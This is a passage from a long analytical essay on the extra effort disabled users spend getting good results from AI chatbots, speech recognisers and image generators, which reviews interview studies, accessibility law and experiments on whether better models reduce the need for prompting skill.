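More disabled users than other users rated the descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but fewer gave the captions that rating (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. That explanation is reasonable for descriptions, and it is worrying because the people who depend on them most may also trust them most. The caption figures are weaker evidence, because about nine in ten of the disabled caption users could hear.

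The surest way for a blind user to check an AI system's output is to ask a sighted person, which is often what the user was trying to avoid. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals about using AI at work. Speaking of AI tools, one called blind people "the group that's probably least able to tell whether they're hallucinating or not". He used AI to analyse error logs, which he thought his sighted colleagues wouldn't do, and worried that a mistake he missed would make him look stupid. Another could only find out whether a description was invented by asking a colleague to look, and didn't want to be the annoying one who always asks.

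*Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), a position paper on charts and graphs, objects to leaving blind readers in this position. It argues that AI models alone don't give people enough ways to check what a chart contains. It says chart publishers and makers of charting software should take responsibility for making charts accessible, sometimes without using a generative model.

### Hearing the answer in order

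A sighted reader can jump to the third step of a reply, but a screen reader user has to listen in sequence unless the reply has headings or other markers that the software can detect. Some of the people Cha and colleagues interviewed found no headings between ChatGPT's answers, so they had to listen to their own prompt again before reaching the reply. After an update, buttons lost their labels and users had to relearn the page. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, beeped at each suggestion and then interrupted the screen reader to announce it.

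These interviews date from 2024 and early 2025, so companies may have fixed some of the faults since. But one participant's first experience with a tool was so bad that he had no interest in finding out whether it had improved.

The content of an answer can be as hard to use as its layout. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who used both chatbots and online forums to solve computer problems. Even when users said they were blind, a chatbot might tell them to click the green button or look at the top right of the screen. Eleven struggled to word their questions. Seven complained of having to state their screen reader, its version, their operating system and their browser at the start of each chat. If they left out "Windows", they might get instructions for a Mac.

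Wrong instructions also make more work for disabled users. When a chatbot invents a menu option, a sighted user can see at a glance that it isn't there, but a blind user has to go through the menu item by item, and may do so again in case she missed something. Some advice was too risky to test. One man refused to follow suggestions to reset a program because that could wipe out the settings that made it usable for him.

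Participants said that listening to a forum thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes, much of it spent on usernames, dates and quoted copies of earlier posts. Ten participants found solutions scattered over several replies, and a correction to the first answer sometimes didn't appear until the twelfth. But the people answering had used screen readers themselves and often gave the exact keys to press.

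Kodandaram and colleagues didn't time anyone, so their interviews can't show which kind of help takes less work. All 14 participants used a chatbot daily, while only five visited forums that often, which suggests they found the chatbots worth the effort. But they were experienced users of both, and someone newly blind might find either one impossible to use.

### Speech that systems cut off or mishear

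When people who stutter pause mid-sentence, a voice assistant can act on the unfinished request. One participant in the foundation's survey, who gets stuck on certain sounds, said that after a long pause "the system thinks I'm done".

Speech systems fail in different ways for different kinds of stuttering. According to Tang and colleagues, people who repeat sounds may see more invented words in automatic captions, while voice assistants more often cut off people whose speech briefly stops. An average score for "stuttered speech" can therefore hide very poor performance for one of these groups.

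In the survey, 121 disabled and 76 nondisabled users of voice assistants described mistakes that had hurt them or made their lives harder. The two groups used voice assistants at similar rates, so this is about 13% of each. Disability in general seems to have made little difference, but Silverman and colleagues report that the problem was especially acute for people who were deaf or hard of hearing, had speech disabilities or had accents. These users described repeating themselves over and over, changing how they spoke, or faking an accent. Only 31 participants had a speech disability, too few to show how common this is.

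Software can take over some of the work of adapting. *STEAMROLLER* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes stuttered speech, corrects the transcript, and reads the result aloud in a copy of the speaker's own voice. To correct the transcript, three copies of a language model each propose a version, and a fourth either accepts one or sends them back for revision, for up to three rounds. A short exchange takes about three seconds.

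They measured its success by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Across four freely available speech recognisers, the average word error rate fell from 31.6% to 18.7%, which is still nearly one error for every five words. A language model that repairs a sentence by guessing may also produce a fluent sentence that the speaker didn't mean. In a trial, 23 people who stutter rated the system 66.9 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, on which 68 is about average.

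When a speech system removes a stutter, the speaker no longer has to repeat herself, but the listener doesn't hear how she talks. Tang and colleagues, one of whom stutters, argue that speech systems should aim for the speaker's comfort and dignity instead of fluency. They report that many people who stutter want the option of captions that keep the repetitions, because pauses and hesitations are part of how they talk. Most people probably want a cleaned-up transcript when ordering a taxi, but in a meeting the system shouldn't remove the stutter by default, because that choice belongs to the speaker.

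### When every word takes effort

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, and about a third of stroke survivors have it. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing, and how much it affects each varies widely from person to person. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, interviewed seven people with aphasia. One compared finding the right words to running a "marathon". He also had a numb right hand, which is common after a stroke and makes typing slow. Some of the seven answered messages with one or two words, or an emoji.

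The usual advice on prompting doesn't help someone who has trouble writing and recalling words. Laban and colleagues suggested putting every requirement into the first message of a new chat, but this means the person has to write their longest message at the start. Word prediction offers limited help because the person has to type the first letters of a word they may be unable to recall.

Friends and relatives manage much better. When one woman could only repeat "grad", someone supplied "graduation". A man who couldn't find the word "sugar" said "coffee", and his mother understood. A husband asked, "Do you mean chicken?" Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs use "collaborative effort" for the work that speaker and listener share. Here the listener does nearly all of it, offering guesses that the speaker can accept with a nod. A chatbot could do the same by offering a few short interpretations to choose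 from, perhaps as pictures.

Mao and colleagues built four prototypes, using images to confirm meaning and AI to build sentences and correct errors. Eight people with aphasia tried them. The prototypes showed promise, though they sometimes misjudged what the user meant. Such mistakes are especially hard on people with aphasia, because correcting them takes more words. One woman felt guilty after saying "Monday" when she meant "Wednesday". If a system had turned her slip into a polished sentence, the mistake would have been harder to suspect.

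A system's replies can also be hard to follow. One participant said that since her stroke she had found it hard to understand people who "say too much at once". Another disliked updates because each one meant relearning the program.

Some people who can't rely on speech use an augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) device, which speaks the words or pictures they select. Of the 27 users of such devices or apps in the foundation's survey, 30% said that people always understood the device's voice, and another 52% said that people mostly did. Software may do worse than people. One participant in the survey called automatic captions "horrible at transcribing speech that is generated by some AAC devices". A person may therefore spend minutes composing a sentence that the software then transcribes incorrectly.

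### Prompting routines and neurodivergent users

Many people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism find it hard to start a task, organise it or switch between parts of it. Writing a good prompt requires some of the same abilities, because the user has to decide what the task is and put its parts in order.

*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (Sesari, Mogos and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Glazko and colleagues (2025) that drew on the experiences of neurodivergent "power users", who used AI to help them start tasks they were stuck on, order their thoughts and get through periods of fatigue. To get this help reliably, someone who loses track of long instructions may have to ask for one step at a time, repeat the request when the chatbot forgets it, and keep a stock of prompts that have worked before. It is unknown how much effort these routines take to build,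 and power users are a poor guide because they are the ones who succeeded. An autistic participant with ADHD in the foundation's survey had trouble getting started because learning to use AI often meant reading technical documents that were "a wall of text".

One of the main uses that Glazko and colleagues reported was masking, which means hiding neurodivergent traits to meet other people's expectations. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot to add a greeting and some small talk to a blunt email. This saves her effort and may save her job, but it doesn't reduce the pressure from her colleagues to mask. Tang and colleagues would prefer systems that help neurotypical people understand their neurodivergent colleagues. An employee can start using a chatbot to mask today, but these systems would need her colleagues to take part.

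### The access labour that AI removes

AI also spares many of the same people work that they had done for years. A blind programmer told Cha and colleagues that he used to go through a thousand lines of code character by character to find an error, which could take a whole day. He now pastes the code into ChatGPT to find errors such as a missing parenthesis on line 998. Another had to memorise the order of the columns in a table of running programs because his screen reader didn't distinguish them. He now copies the table into a chatbot and asks for the figure he wants.

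Participants asked sighted colleagues for help less often. One pointed out that each request uses two people's paid time and that asking gets harder with repetition. He described AI as "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me". Those who had built their own accessibility tools in the evenings built fewer of them, or had AI write the code. One man in Brazil couldn't justify spending 20,000 reais (about $4,000) on a braille display, and found that a chatbot subscription gave him some of the same help for far less money.

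AI also let some of them keep their blindness private. One participant had lost contracts "many, many, many times" after clients learned that he was blind. When a client sends a screenshot, he and others can ask AI to describe it without telling the client why they need a description. Using AI reduced how much they had to disclose, whereas most users have to disclose something about themselves to get a good answer.

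But people limit what they will show an AI, and disabled people appear no more willing than others to give up privacy for access. In the foundation's survey, 60% of description users preferred AI to a human for reading sensitive papers if the tool didn't keep or share the images. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users still preferred AI, compared with 28% of nondisabled users.

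The survey also supports the claim that AI helps. Among people who used AI for notes and writing, 55% of blind and low-vision users called it extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted users. A disabled student valued a tutor that splits assignments into small steps and "never thinks I'm stupid". At work, 56% of AI users said it made their jobs easier and 44% said it made them harder, with no major difference by disability.

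In many of these cases, someone else created the original barrier. *I Don't Trust Any Professional Research Tool* (2026) describes blind researchers who upload badly made PDFs to ChatGPT and ask what is on each page. The publisher could have made the PDF readable once, for everybody. AI has made the workaround much faster, but it still takes upkeep. One researcher keeps asking friends which tools they use so that she has a backup when her current one stops working.

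Such workarounds can be unreliable. A blind job applicant in the foundation's survey took an automated test that asked questions about pictures and had ChatGPT describe them, but the descriptions kept changing. The applicant didn't get the job and suspected that the inconsistency was part of the reason.

### Disabled developers and GitHub Copilot

If AI removes much of the access labour, disabled programmers might produce more. Sesari and colleagues looked for such a change on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They searched user profiles for words such as "deaf", "blind", "autism" and "ADHD", then read the profiles to remove those that used the words in another sense. They dropped the search term "ADD" (attention deficit disorder) because all 51 profiles they sampled used it as an ordinary word, as in "Add a bio". This left 199 active developers who described themselves as disabled.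 They compared these developers' activity before and after 18 December 2024, when Copilot became free for everyone.

In six of the seven groups large enough to test, the typical developer saved changes to the code less often afterwards. In five of those six, the number of lines added or removed went up. Nearly all these shifts could have been due to chance. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant one was a rise in lines changed among 45 people who called themselves simply "disabled". The shifts didn't differ significantly between the disability groups, or between them and 70 comparison developers.

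This doesn't show that Copilot failed to help. The researchers couldn't see who used it, and anyone willing to pay could have started using it earlier. Some groups had as few as 13 members, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The search terms also included none for people with limited use of their hands, who might gain most from a tool that types for them.

Even a perfectly accurate count of code would not measure what the blind programmers described. If a programmer used to finish her work at nine in the evening and now finishes the same work at five, her output on GitHub is unchanged. Sesari and colleagues recommend combining GitHub records with questions about effort and independence.

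### Who supplies the recordings

A speech recogniser trained mostly on fluent speakers can learn an individual's voice if that person records samples for it, a step fluent speakers don't need. Tang and colleagues object to the extra work that such personalised systems demand. They also warn that relying on these systems shifts responsibility to disabled users and distracts developers from improving the system for everyone.

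The recording may also be unpleasant, because hearing their own stutter brings on strong emotions for many people who stutter. Tang and colleagues found that the setting matters. In their project, people who stutter recorded conversations with one another, and some found this rewarding.

Whether the work is worth it for the individual depends on how long it takes to pay off:

days to break even = minutes spent recording ÷ minutes saved per day

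In a hypothetical case, someone who spends two hours recording her speech to train a recogniser, and then saves three minutes a day by using it, recovers the time after 40 days. That is worthwhile if the recogniser lasts for years, but not if illness is changing her speech or each company requires its own recordings. There are no measurements of the real times, so the concern that this work is shifted onto disabled people is well argued but untested.

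Training one shared system on recordings from a limited number of people spreads the benefit to more users. Xu and colleagues used 25 hours of English recordings from 48 people who stutter. When they trained a small recogniser further on speech that their system had repaired, its error rate fell from 21.5% to 18.3%. With a different training setting, it fell by less than one percentage point. Running the full repair system with the same recogniser lowered the rate to 15.4%. If the gains hold for new speakers, new users would benefit without having to record anything.

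A shared model will probably never be enough for someone whose speech only close relatives can understand. Personal recordings may give her a poor service where she would otherwise have none. Some disabled people also want to do this work. A deaf or hard-of-hearing participant in the foundation's survey asked to be able to correct captions so that the system would learn from the corrections. Another wanted developers to include people with speech differences in training and testing. A company can grant both requests, but granting only the first does not fix the general fault.

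By the cheapest-avoider test, developers should make their systems handle the pauses and repetitions that many speakers share, and ask individuals for speech samples only for what remains. They could also pay for the samples.

### What accessibility law reaches

The World Wide Web Consortium publishes the main technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, and released version 2.2 in 2023. The guidelines set testable rules at three levels, and laws usually require the middle one, AA. Software must be able to read the name of every button, people must be able to operate a page from the keyboard, and a page's code must identify its visible headings as headings. If a chatbot complied, blind users would avoid many of the faults that Cha and colleagues recorded.

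The rules apply much less to the chatbot's answers. One forbids instructions that rely only on colour, shape or position, but it covers only instructions for using the page itself, so it doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a user to "click the green button" in another program. Under another rule, new in version 2.2, people shouldn't have to enter the same information twice in one process. A new chat probably counts as a new process, so a user may still have to name her screen reader again. No rule requires replies to be correct or brief, or the system to understand short prompts.

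The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, covers a list of consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, e-books, banking and online shopping. It exempts very small service companies. The list does not name general chatbots, although a bank's customer-service chatbot would normally count as part of the banking service. A covered product that uses speech must offer an alternative to spoken input. The maker can meet this requirement by adding a keyboard, even if the product still cannot recognise stuttered speech. A keyboard may be no easier for a person with aphasia who finds speaking difficult and typing even harder.

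The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 imposes general duties, such as requiring employers to make reasonable accommodations. A 2024 rule under the Act requires the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Private businesses have no comparable technical rule, and courts disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online.

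Disabled people also usually have to ask for accommodation. One physically disabled job applicant in the foundation's survey had to submit a video of his face from several angles. He couldn't hold his phone or turn his head to the right, so a caregiver helped him. The Act could support a demand for another method, but he would have to reveal his disability to a possible employer and argue his case, which is also access labour.

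The Act's rules on communication come closest to covering the effort of being understood. Public bodies must communicate as effectively with disabled people as with others, and businesses open to the public have a similar duty to provide communication aids. Under government guidance, allowing more time for someone who uses a communication device may be enough to meet these rules. A clinic that replaced its receptionist with a voice assistant would probably still have to give patients that extra time, though only the assistant's maker could make the assistant wait longer.

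## Whether better models remove the need for prompting skill

Kilpatrick expected better models to cut the effort of getting good results to a tenth of what it was. If he is right, the differences between users should shrink without anyone teaching them to prompt. But people's results could become more equal while the work behind them stays unequal. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, set out a simple mathematical model that keeps results and work apart. In it, the quality of a result is

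Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where θ (theta) is the AI model's capacity to turn prompts into good results, s is the user's prompting skill, and x is the effort she puts into writing and revising prompts. Capacity and skill are both above 0 and at most 1. With no effort, quality is 0. Each further unit of effort adds less than the one before, and quality approaches 1, a perfect result, without reaching it.

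Effort costs the user k per unit in time and concentration, so her net benefit is

U = Q − kx

She does best by working until one more unit of effort would add only as much quality as it costs. Extra effort adds quality at the rate θs × exp(−θsx). At the best stopping point this rate equals k, which means that exp(−θsx) = k ÷ (θs). It follows that her quality and effort at that point are

Q* = 1 − k ÷ (θs)

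x* = ln(θs ÷ k) ÷ (θs)

### Closer results, unequal work

Three invented users show what happens when capacity doubles from 0.5 to 1. Ruth writes good prompts (skill 0.8), and effort costs her little (0.1 per unit). Owen has the same effort cost but half the skill (0.4). Dina is as skilled as Ruth, but effort costs her three times as much (0.3), perhaps because she types with a switch or has only a few minutes between shifts.

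| User | Capacity | Effort | Quality | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (skill 0.8, cost 0.1) | 0.5 | 3.47 | 0.750 | 0.403 |
| Ruth | 1 | 2.60 | 0.875 | 0.615 |
| Owen (skill 0.4, cost 0.1) | 0.5 | 3.47 | 0.500 | 0.153 |
| Owen | 1 | 3.47 | 0.750 | 0.403 |
| Dina (skill 0.8, cost 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Dina | 1 | 1.23 | 0.625 | 0.257 |

The gap in quality between Ruth and Owen halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. The gap in net benefit narrows only from 0.25 to about 0.21, because Ruth now does a quarter less work while Owen does as much as before. The better model has therefore removed about 15% of Owen's disadvantage, although someone who compared only their results would think it had removed half.

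Kilpatrick's forecast does hold in one respect. Doubling the capacity halves the effort needed for a result of the same quality, so Owen could have matched his old result with half the work. But he gains more by working as hard as before and getting a better result.

Dina's results improve more than anyone's, and the gap in quality between her and Ruth falls from 0.50 to 0.25. But the gap in net benefit barely changes, from 0.37 to 0.36, because the better model makes extra work worthwhile for Dina and lets Ruth work less.

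According to the formula, the user's effort rises with the model's capacity only while θs is below about 2.72k. Above that threshold, effort falls as capacity increases. The published paper says only that effort "may change" as capacity increases, but a draft with the same title, by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), says that it "also rises". That is wrong when k is close to zero, as they assume, because θs is then far above the threshold for nearly everyone.

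A user gives up when θs is no greater than k, because even the first bit of effort then costs more than it adds. Dina would give up with any model whose capacity was 0.375 or less, while Ruth would carry on until capacity fell to 0.125. Someone with Owen's skill and Dina's cost would not use the weaker model. She would use the better one, reaching a quality of 0.25 and gaining about as little as Dina did before the upgrade. A survey of users might then show a wider spread of results, even though nobody was worse off, because it would include people who had previously stayed away.

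Jahani and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that θs is greater than k. They also take k to be small, reasoning that trying another prompt takes little effort. That is reasonable for a fast typist with time to spare, but much less so for a person with aphasia or a blind user who has to listen to each reply in full.

The formula also can't show whether skill will eventually stop mattering. Capacity can't exceed 1, so the better model in the example is already as good as a model can be, and Owen will never catch up with Ruth. If capacity could grow without limit, everyone's quality would approach 1 and the differences would disappear. Jahani and colleagues call their formulas illustrative, and their experiments don't measure where the limit on capacity is.

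### Copying a picture

In December 2023, Jahani and colleagues asked people to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. They analysed the work of 1,893 people, each randomly assigned to one of three OpenAI systems: DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt. Each person saw one of 15 pictures and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best attempt was among the top fifth.

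A program scored how closely each image resembled the original. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were 24% longer, and the gap in length grew with each attempt. The extra words contained about the same share of nouns and adjectives as the rest, so they probably added description rather than padding.

To find out how much of the improvement came from the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. The images improved by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The remaining 48% came from people writing different prompts when they had the better system (the shares were estimated separately, so they don't add up to exactly 100%). When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through DALL-E 2, the images were no better than those from the DALL-E 2 users' own prompts, so fuller descriptions helped only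 when the system could make use of them.

The even split is uncertain. The estimate for changed prompts was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but their true share could be well above or below half. When the same images were scored in other ways, the estimates were 45% and 56%.

GPT-4's rewriting of the participants' prompts erased 58% of the gain from the better system. It often added details or changed the phrasing, which may make a picture more attractive but makes it a less exact copy. The participants didn't know their prompts were being changed, so they couldn't correct for it.

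The formula can produce an even split, but not if effort is only a small burden. If Dina kept to her old effort after the upgrade, her quality would rise from 0.25 to 0.44. Her extra effort raises it to 0.625, so each step contributes half. If Ruth kept to her old effort, her quality would rise from 0.75 to 0.94, but she prefers to work less, which lowers it to 0.875. Either prompting was a greater burden for the participants than Jahani and colleagues assume, or the formula leaves something out, such as people learning what the new system can do. The second seems more likely, since a cash prize would also have encouraged people to work past the point where Ruth would stop.

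The upgrade improved the lowest-scoring results by an estimated 0.022 and the highest-scoring by 0.011, mainly because good copies had less room to improve. The gain from changed prompts did not clearly differ between the two groups. MIT Sloan quotes Jahani as saying that advances in models "can actually help reduce inequality in output". The experiment measured people's output but not how much effort it took. It also couldn't show who would have given up, because the researchers excluded anyone who wrote fewer than ten prompts.

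In an appendix to the draft, Jahani and colleagues report that frequent programmers, men and older participants did worse on average, while people who said their jobs required critical thinking did better. The ability to describe a picture closely may have little to do with computer experience. The age finding covers overall scores, so it doesn't show whether older people gained more or less from the better system.

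Many participants also treated the exchange as a conversation, relying on common ground that the system did not have. The researchers told them that the system would treat every prompt separately, but on the second attempt many still referred back to their first prompt, and scores dipped as a result. They mostly stopped doing this from the third attempt, after it had failed once.

### Designing a logo

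The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, had 1,857 participants, bringing the total to 3,750. It used the same image generators, which were old by then, but this time people designed a logo from a short brief. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont that wanted a logo with a pine tree, hops and barley for its beer labels and merchandise.

Because a logo has no correct answer, another AI model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of images and chose the one that better fitted the brief. The better image generator raised scores by 0.57 standard deviations, three times the effect in the copying task. About 93% of that gain came from the image generator. The other 7%, attributed to changed prompts, could have been chance. Automatically rewriting prompts made no significant difference.

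In the logo task, people using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about a quarter longer, as they had when copying pictures, but the extra writing brought almost no benefit. They couldn't have known this because each person used only one system. People may therefore keep putting in effort that a better model makes unnecessary.

Jahani and colleagues have a second formula for tasks like this, in which quality has no upper limit:

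Q = ln(1 + (θ + s)x)

Under this formula, effort always rises with capacity. But when a model improves slightly, changes in prompting account for only k ÷ (θ + s) of the gain, which is a small share if effort burdens the user little. This prediction fits the logo result better than the first formula fits the copying result.

The quality scores should be read with some caution. The researchers also had people judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, and for some briefs the judges agreed no more often than chance. The 7% therefore reflects one small AI model's scores. The wording of the prompt might have mattered far more to a brewery owner with a firm idea of the logo she wanted.

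That owner would be more like the tenant in Leeds. Many different letters would have suited the tenant, just as many logos would suit a brewery, but a letter that wasn't based on English law or that contained a threat would have been useless, however well written. Much everyday work probably mixes fixed requirements with free choices, so neither experiment alone is enough to predict how much prompting will matter.

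David Holtz, one of the researchers, thinks users will have to keep learning how to prompt. In Columbia Business School's *Better AI Doesn't Always Mean Better Outcomes*, he compares prompting to managing people, who each need slightly different handling, and says "every model is going to have its idiosyncrasies". The participants learned by trial and error within half an hour. But if Holtz is right, they would have to do it again with each new model, and Ruth can spare the half hour more easily than Dina.

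### Old advice, newer models

Text models have already made some prompting skill unnecessary. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that people using GPT-3 had to supply examples and set out their text in a pattern for the model to continue, but that from GPT-3.5 onwards they could just say what they wanted. The review still lists sensitivity to prompt wording among the weaknesses that lasted from GPT-3 to GPT-5.

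The best-known technique, asking a model to think step by step, is also becoming less useful. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which the instruction added very little for models that already reason before they answer. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) suggests that it may even interfere with how such models tend to work through a problem.

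*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) explains why asking a model to reason step by step can seem to add little. The researchers gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its score by only 2.7 points over asking for the final answer alone. But on 79% of the problems, the model wrote a long answer even when asked for only the final one. When the researchers started the model's answer and cut it off after a few words, leaving no room to reason, the gain from step-by-step reasoning was 16.0 points.

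Writing out the reasoning therefore still helped a great deal, but users no longer had to ask for it. This is the clearest case of a better model removing the need for a prompting skill. The skill was adding one sentence, the same for every problem, so developers could easily build it in.

Many guides tell people to include examples in a prompt, but this advice can now backfire. Ariel and colleagues placed five example problems, with answers but no working, before school mathematics questions that asked for only the final answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.67 points across 29 smaller models. The models copied the style of the examples and nearly stopped writing out their reasoning, with the share of long answers dropping from 43.7% to 4.0%. When the researchers forced short answers both with and without the examples, so that the models couldn't write out their reasoning in either case,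 the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

The strict rules that Khan tested show a similar reversal. The rules limited the model to the numbers in the problem and barred outside common sense. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. With a simple step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the missing guests twice and calculated too few bags. The strict rules prevented that mistake, and GPT-4o scored 97% with them and 93% without. GPT-5 scored 94.0% with them and 96.4% without. The GPT-4o gain is a difference of four problems in a hundred, so only the GPT-5 result, from 1,317 problems, is solid.

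### Differences between families of models

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested whether all techniques fade at the same rate, using 195 programming tasks and an older and a newer model from each of three families. The table shows how many more or fewer tasks the models solved with each technique than with a plain request, averaged over three runs. The older model's figure comes first in each cell.

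| Models | Two worked examples | Step-by-step instruction | Right and wrong examples of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, then GPT-4o | +10.2%, then +2.8% | −1.2%, then −2.0% | +8.2%, then +9.3% |
| Qwen2, then Qwen2.5 | −5.5%, then +2.4% | −3.2%, then −1.3% | −5.1%, then +6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, then Mistral Large | +11.0%, then +11.8% | +10.0%, then −3.8% | +6.6%, then +12.2% |

Worked examples lost most of their value between the two GPT models, became useful between the two Qwen models and stayed useful for Mistral. A person who switched from one company's chatbot to another's could therefore find that giving examples helped more or less than before, whichever model was better overall.

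Rudyk and colleagues conclude that newer GPT models need structured prompts less. Their figures support this for worked examples, but not for prompts that combine right and wrong reasoning, which helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5. This was the only technique that helped all three newer models by more than 5%. It also takes the most work, since somebody has to write two sound explanations and two faulty ones for the model to compare. Hardly anyone would do that for a single letter, though a software company might do it once and reuse the prompt thousands of times.

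These differences are small, with even the largest gains amounting to about a dozen tasks out of 195. The two Mistral models also differ greatly in size, so comparing them mixes the effect of a newer version with that of a bigger model. All six models are now more than two years old. The results are more useful as evidence that techniques age unevenly than as a guide to which ones to use today.

### Does rewording still change the answer?

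Models can react not only to techniques that users add on purpose, but also to differences in wording that users thought made no difference. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models in a series are less sensitive to such differences than smaller ones, and that models trained for chat are less sensitive than the raw versions they came from. Including a single example in the prompt also reduces sensitivity substantially, but the user has to find one.

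*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, cites less encouraging research on the chat version of Llama 2. Average scores improved from the smallest model to the largest, but the spread of scores between different wordings grew slightly. For the largest model, the best and worst wordings were 45 points apart. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two lines of research measure sensitivity differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. But size alone evidently doesn't guarantee that wording will stop mattering.

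The problem also affects specialists. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested models by giving them the same biological data and asking for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Some models returned almost the same list both times, while others returned lists with hardly any genes in common. Yet repeating either prompt could give a very stable list. A biologist who checked her result by repeating her prompt would have been falsely reassured, because a slight rewording might have produced a very different list.

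Sensitivity to wording differs from the unreliability Laban and colleagues found, where the same facts led to good and bad answers largely by luck. A user can discover bad luck by asking the same question again, but she has to rephrase the question to discover that wording matters, which takes more effort and leaves her with two answers to choose between.

### Training models to ignore wording

Sadrieh's own research aims to remove the problem in training instead of asking users to find the right words. The usual approach is to train a model on several wordings of each instruction. Each wording produces a gradient, a set of small changes to the model's internal numbers that would improve its answer to that wording. Training normally averages these changes, but they often conflict. For 57% of the internal numbers, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging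 cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the changes.

One of his methods averages only the changes that go in the dominant direction. Suppose three wordings would change a number by +3, +2 and −1. The ordinary average is about +1.3. The method drops the −1, because most of the total change is positive, and averages the other two to get +2.5. It also discards very small changes. A second method drops changes at random and scales up the rest before resolving conflicts in the same way.

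Sadrieh tested both methods on four models from two families. When he retrained all of a model's parameters, the methods nearly halved how much its performance on a given question varied with the wording, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more wordings raised accuracy more but did not reliably reduce that variation. It isn't known whether the methods work on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

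In the thesis, the combination of a particular wording with a particular question accounted for 54% of the variation on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. A wording that worked well for one question could work badly for the next, and few were best or worst throughout. A course can't teach people the best wording if no wording is best across questions. If developers could train away this kind of sensitivity, they wouldn't make any useful prompting skill obsolete.

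People who write in a second language or a dialect might benefit most from a model that ignored wording. Such a model would have done as well on the exam questions that Pan and colleagues rewrote in other varieties of English as on the originals. It would also have handled the patients' messages in *The Medium is the Message* equally well with or without typing errors. But its training would have to include the way people write in a second language or a dialect, because paraphrases that a model generates in fluent standard English would probably not be enough.

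### Rewording is not the same as leaving something out

Tests of rewording change how a request is phrased but keep its meaning, so a model could pass all of them and still do badly when a request leaves out facts it needs. Real users often write such requests, even when their wording is clear. The tenant's six-word request led to an American letter because it didn't mention England, and rearranging the words would not have helped. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, many opening messages likewise left out symptoms.

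Training a model to ignore wording could even make it miss useful clues. "Flat" and "apartment" mean the same thing, so they would probably be interchangeable in a set of paraphrases. But "flat" is also a clue to where the tenant lives, and a model trained to treat the two words alike might be less likely to use it. Developers would have to choose paraphrases that preserve such clues, and they can't always tell in advance which words carry them.

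The picture-copying experiment involved no text answers, but it is a closer match for what users leave out. Participants could see the picture and the image generator could not, so all its information about the target had to come from them. The better system made a fuller description more worthwhile. The logo designers had no such private knowledge, since the brief on their screens contained every requirement, and the wording of their prompts hardly mattered. This may explain the difference between the two results at least as well as the distinction between fixed and open-ended tasks, though the researchers did not test it.

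If so, better models will help most with requests that include all the necessary information but are badly worded, and least with requests that depend on facts only the user has. The picture-copying task was easier than many real ones because participants could see the target and compare each attempt with it. The tenant, by contrast, didn't know that her arrears were relevant. A model that can use a fuller description is little help to people who don't know what to describe, unless it also asks them clarifying questions.

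Researchers could measure this by collecting real opening messages, asking the users what else they knew, and giving the same messages to successive models. They would then count how many more facts each model needed from the user and how many of those it asked for. Testing whether a model responds consistently to reworded messages can't provide that count, because a model that always asked a tenant which country she lived in and one that always assumed she was American would both get perfect scores.

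## Whether teaching people to prompt narrows the gap

Even if wording didn't affect a model's answers, the model would need facts that only the user has, and a course could teach people to supply them. To narrow the gap between users, the course would have to help those who do worst more than it helps the rest, or reach them first. It would also have to improve on what people gain from AI without it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, randomly assigned 1,174 adults to do a business task with or without an AI assistant. The assistant helped everyone, and people with less education gained substantially more. Education still affected how effectively people used the assistant, so teaching still has room to help.

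### What courses teach, and who already does it

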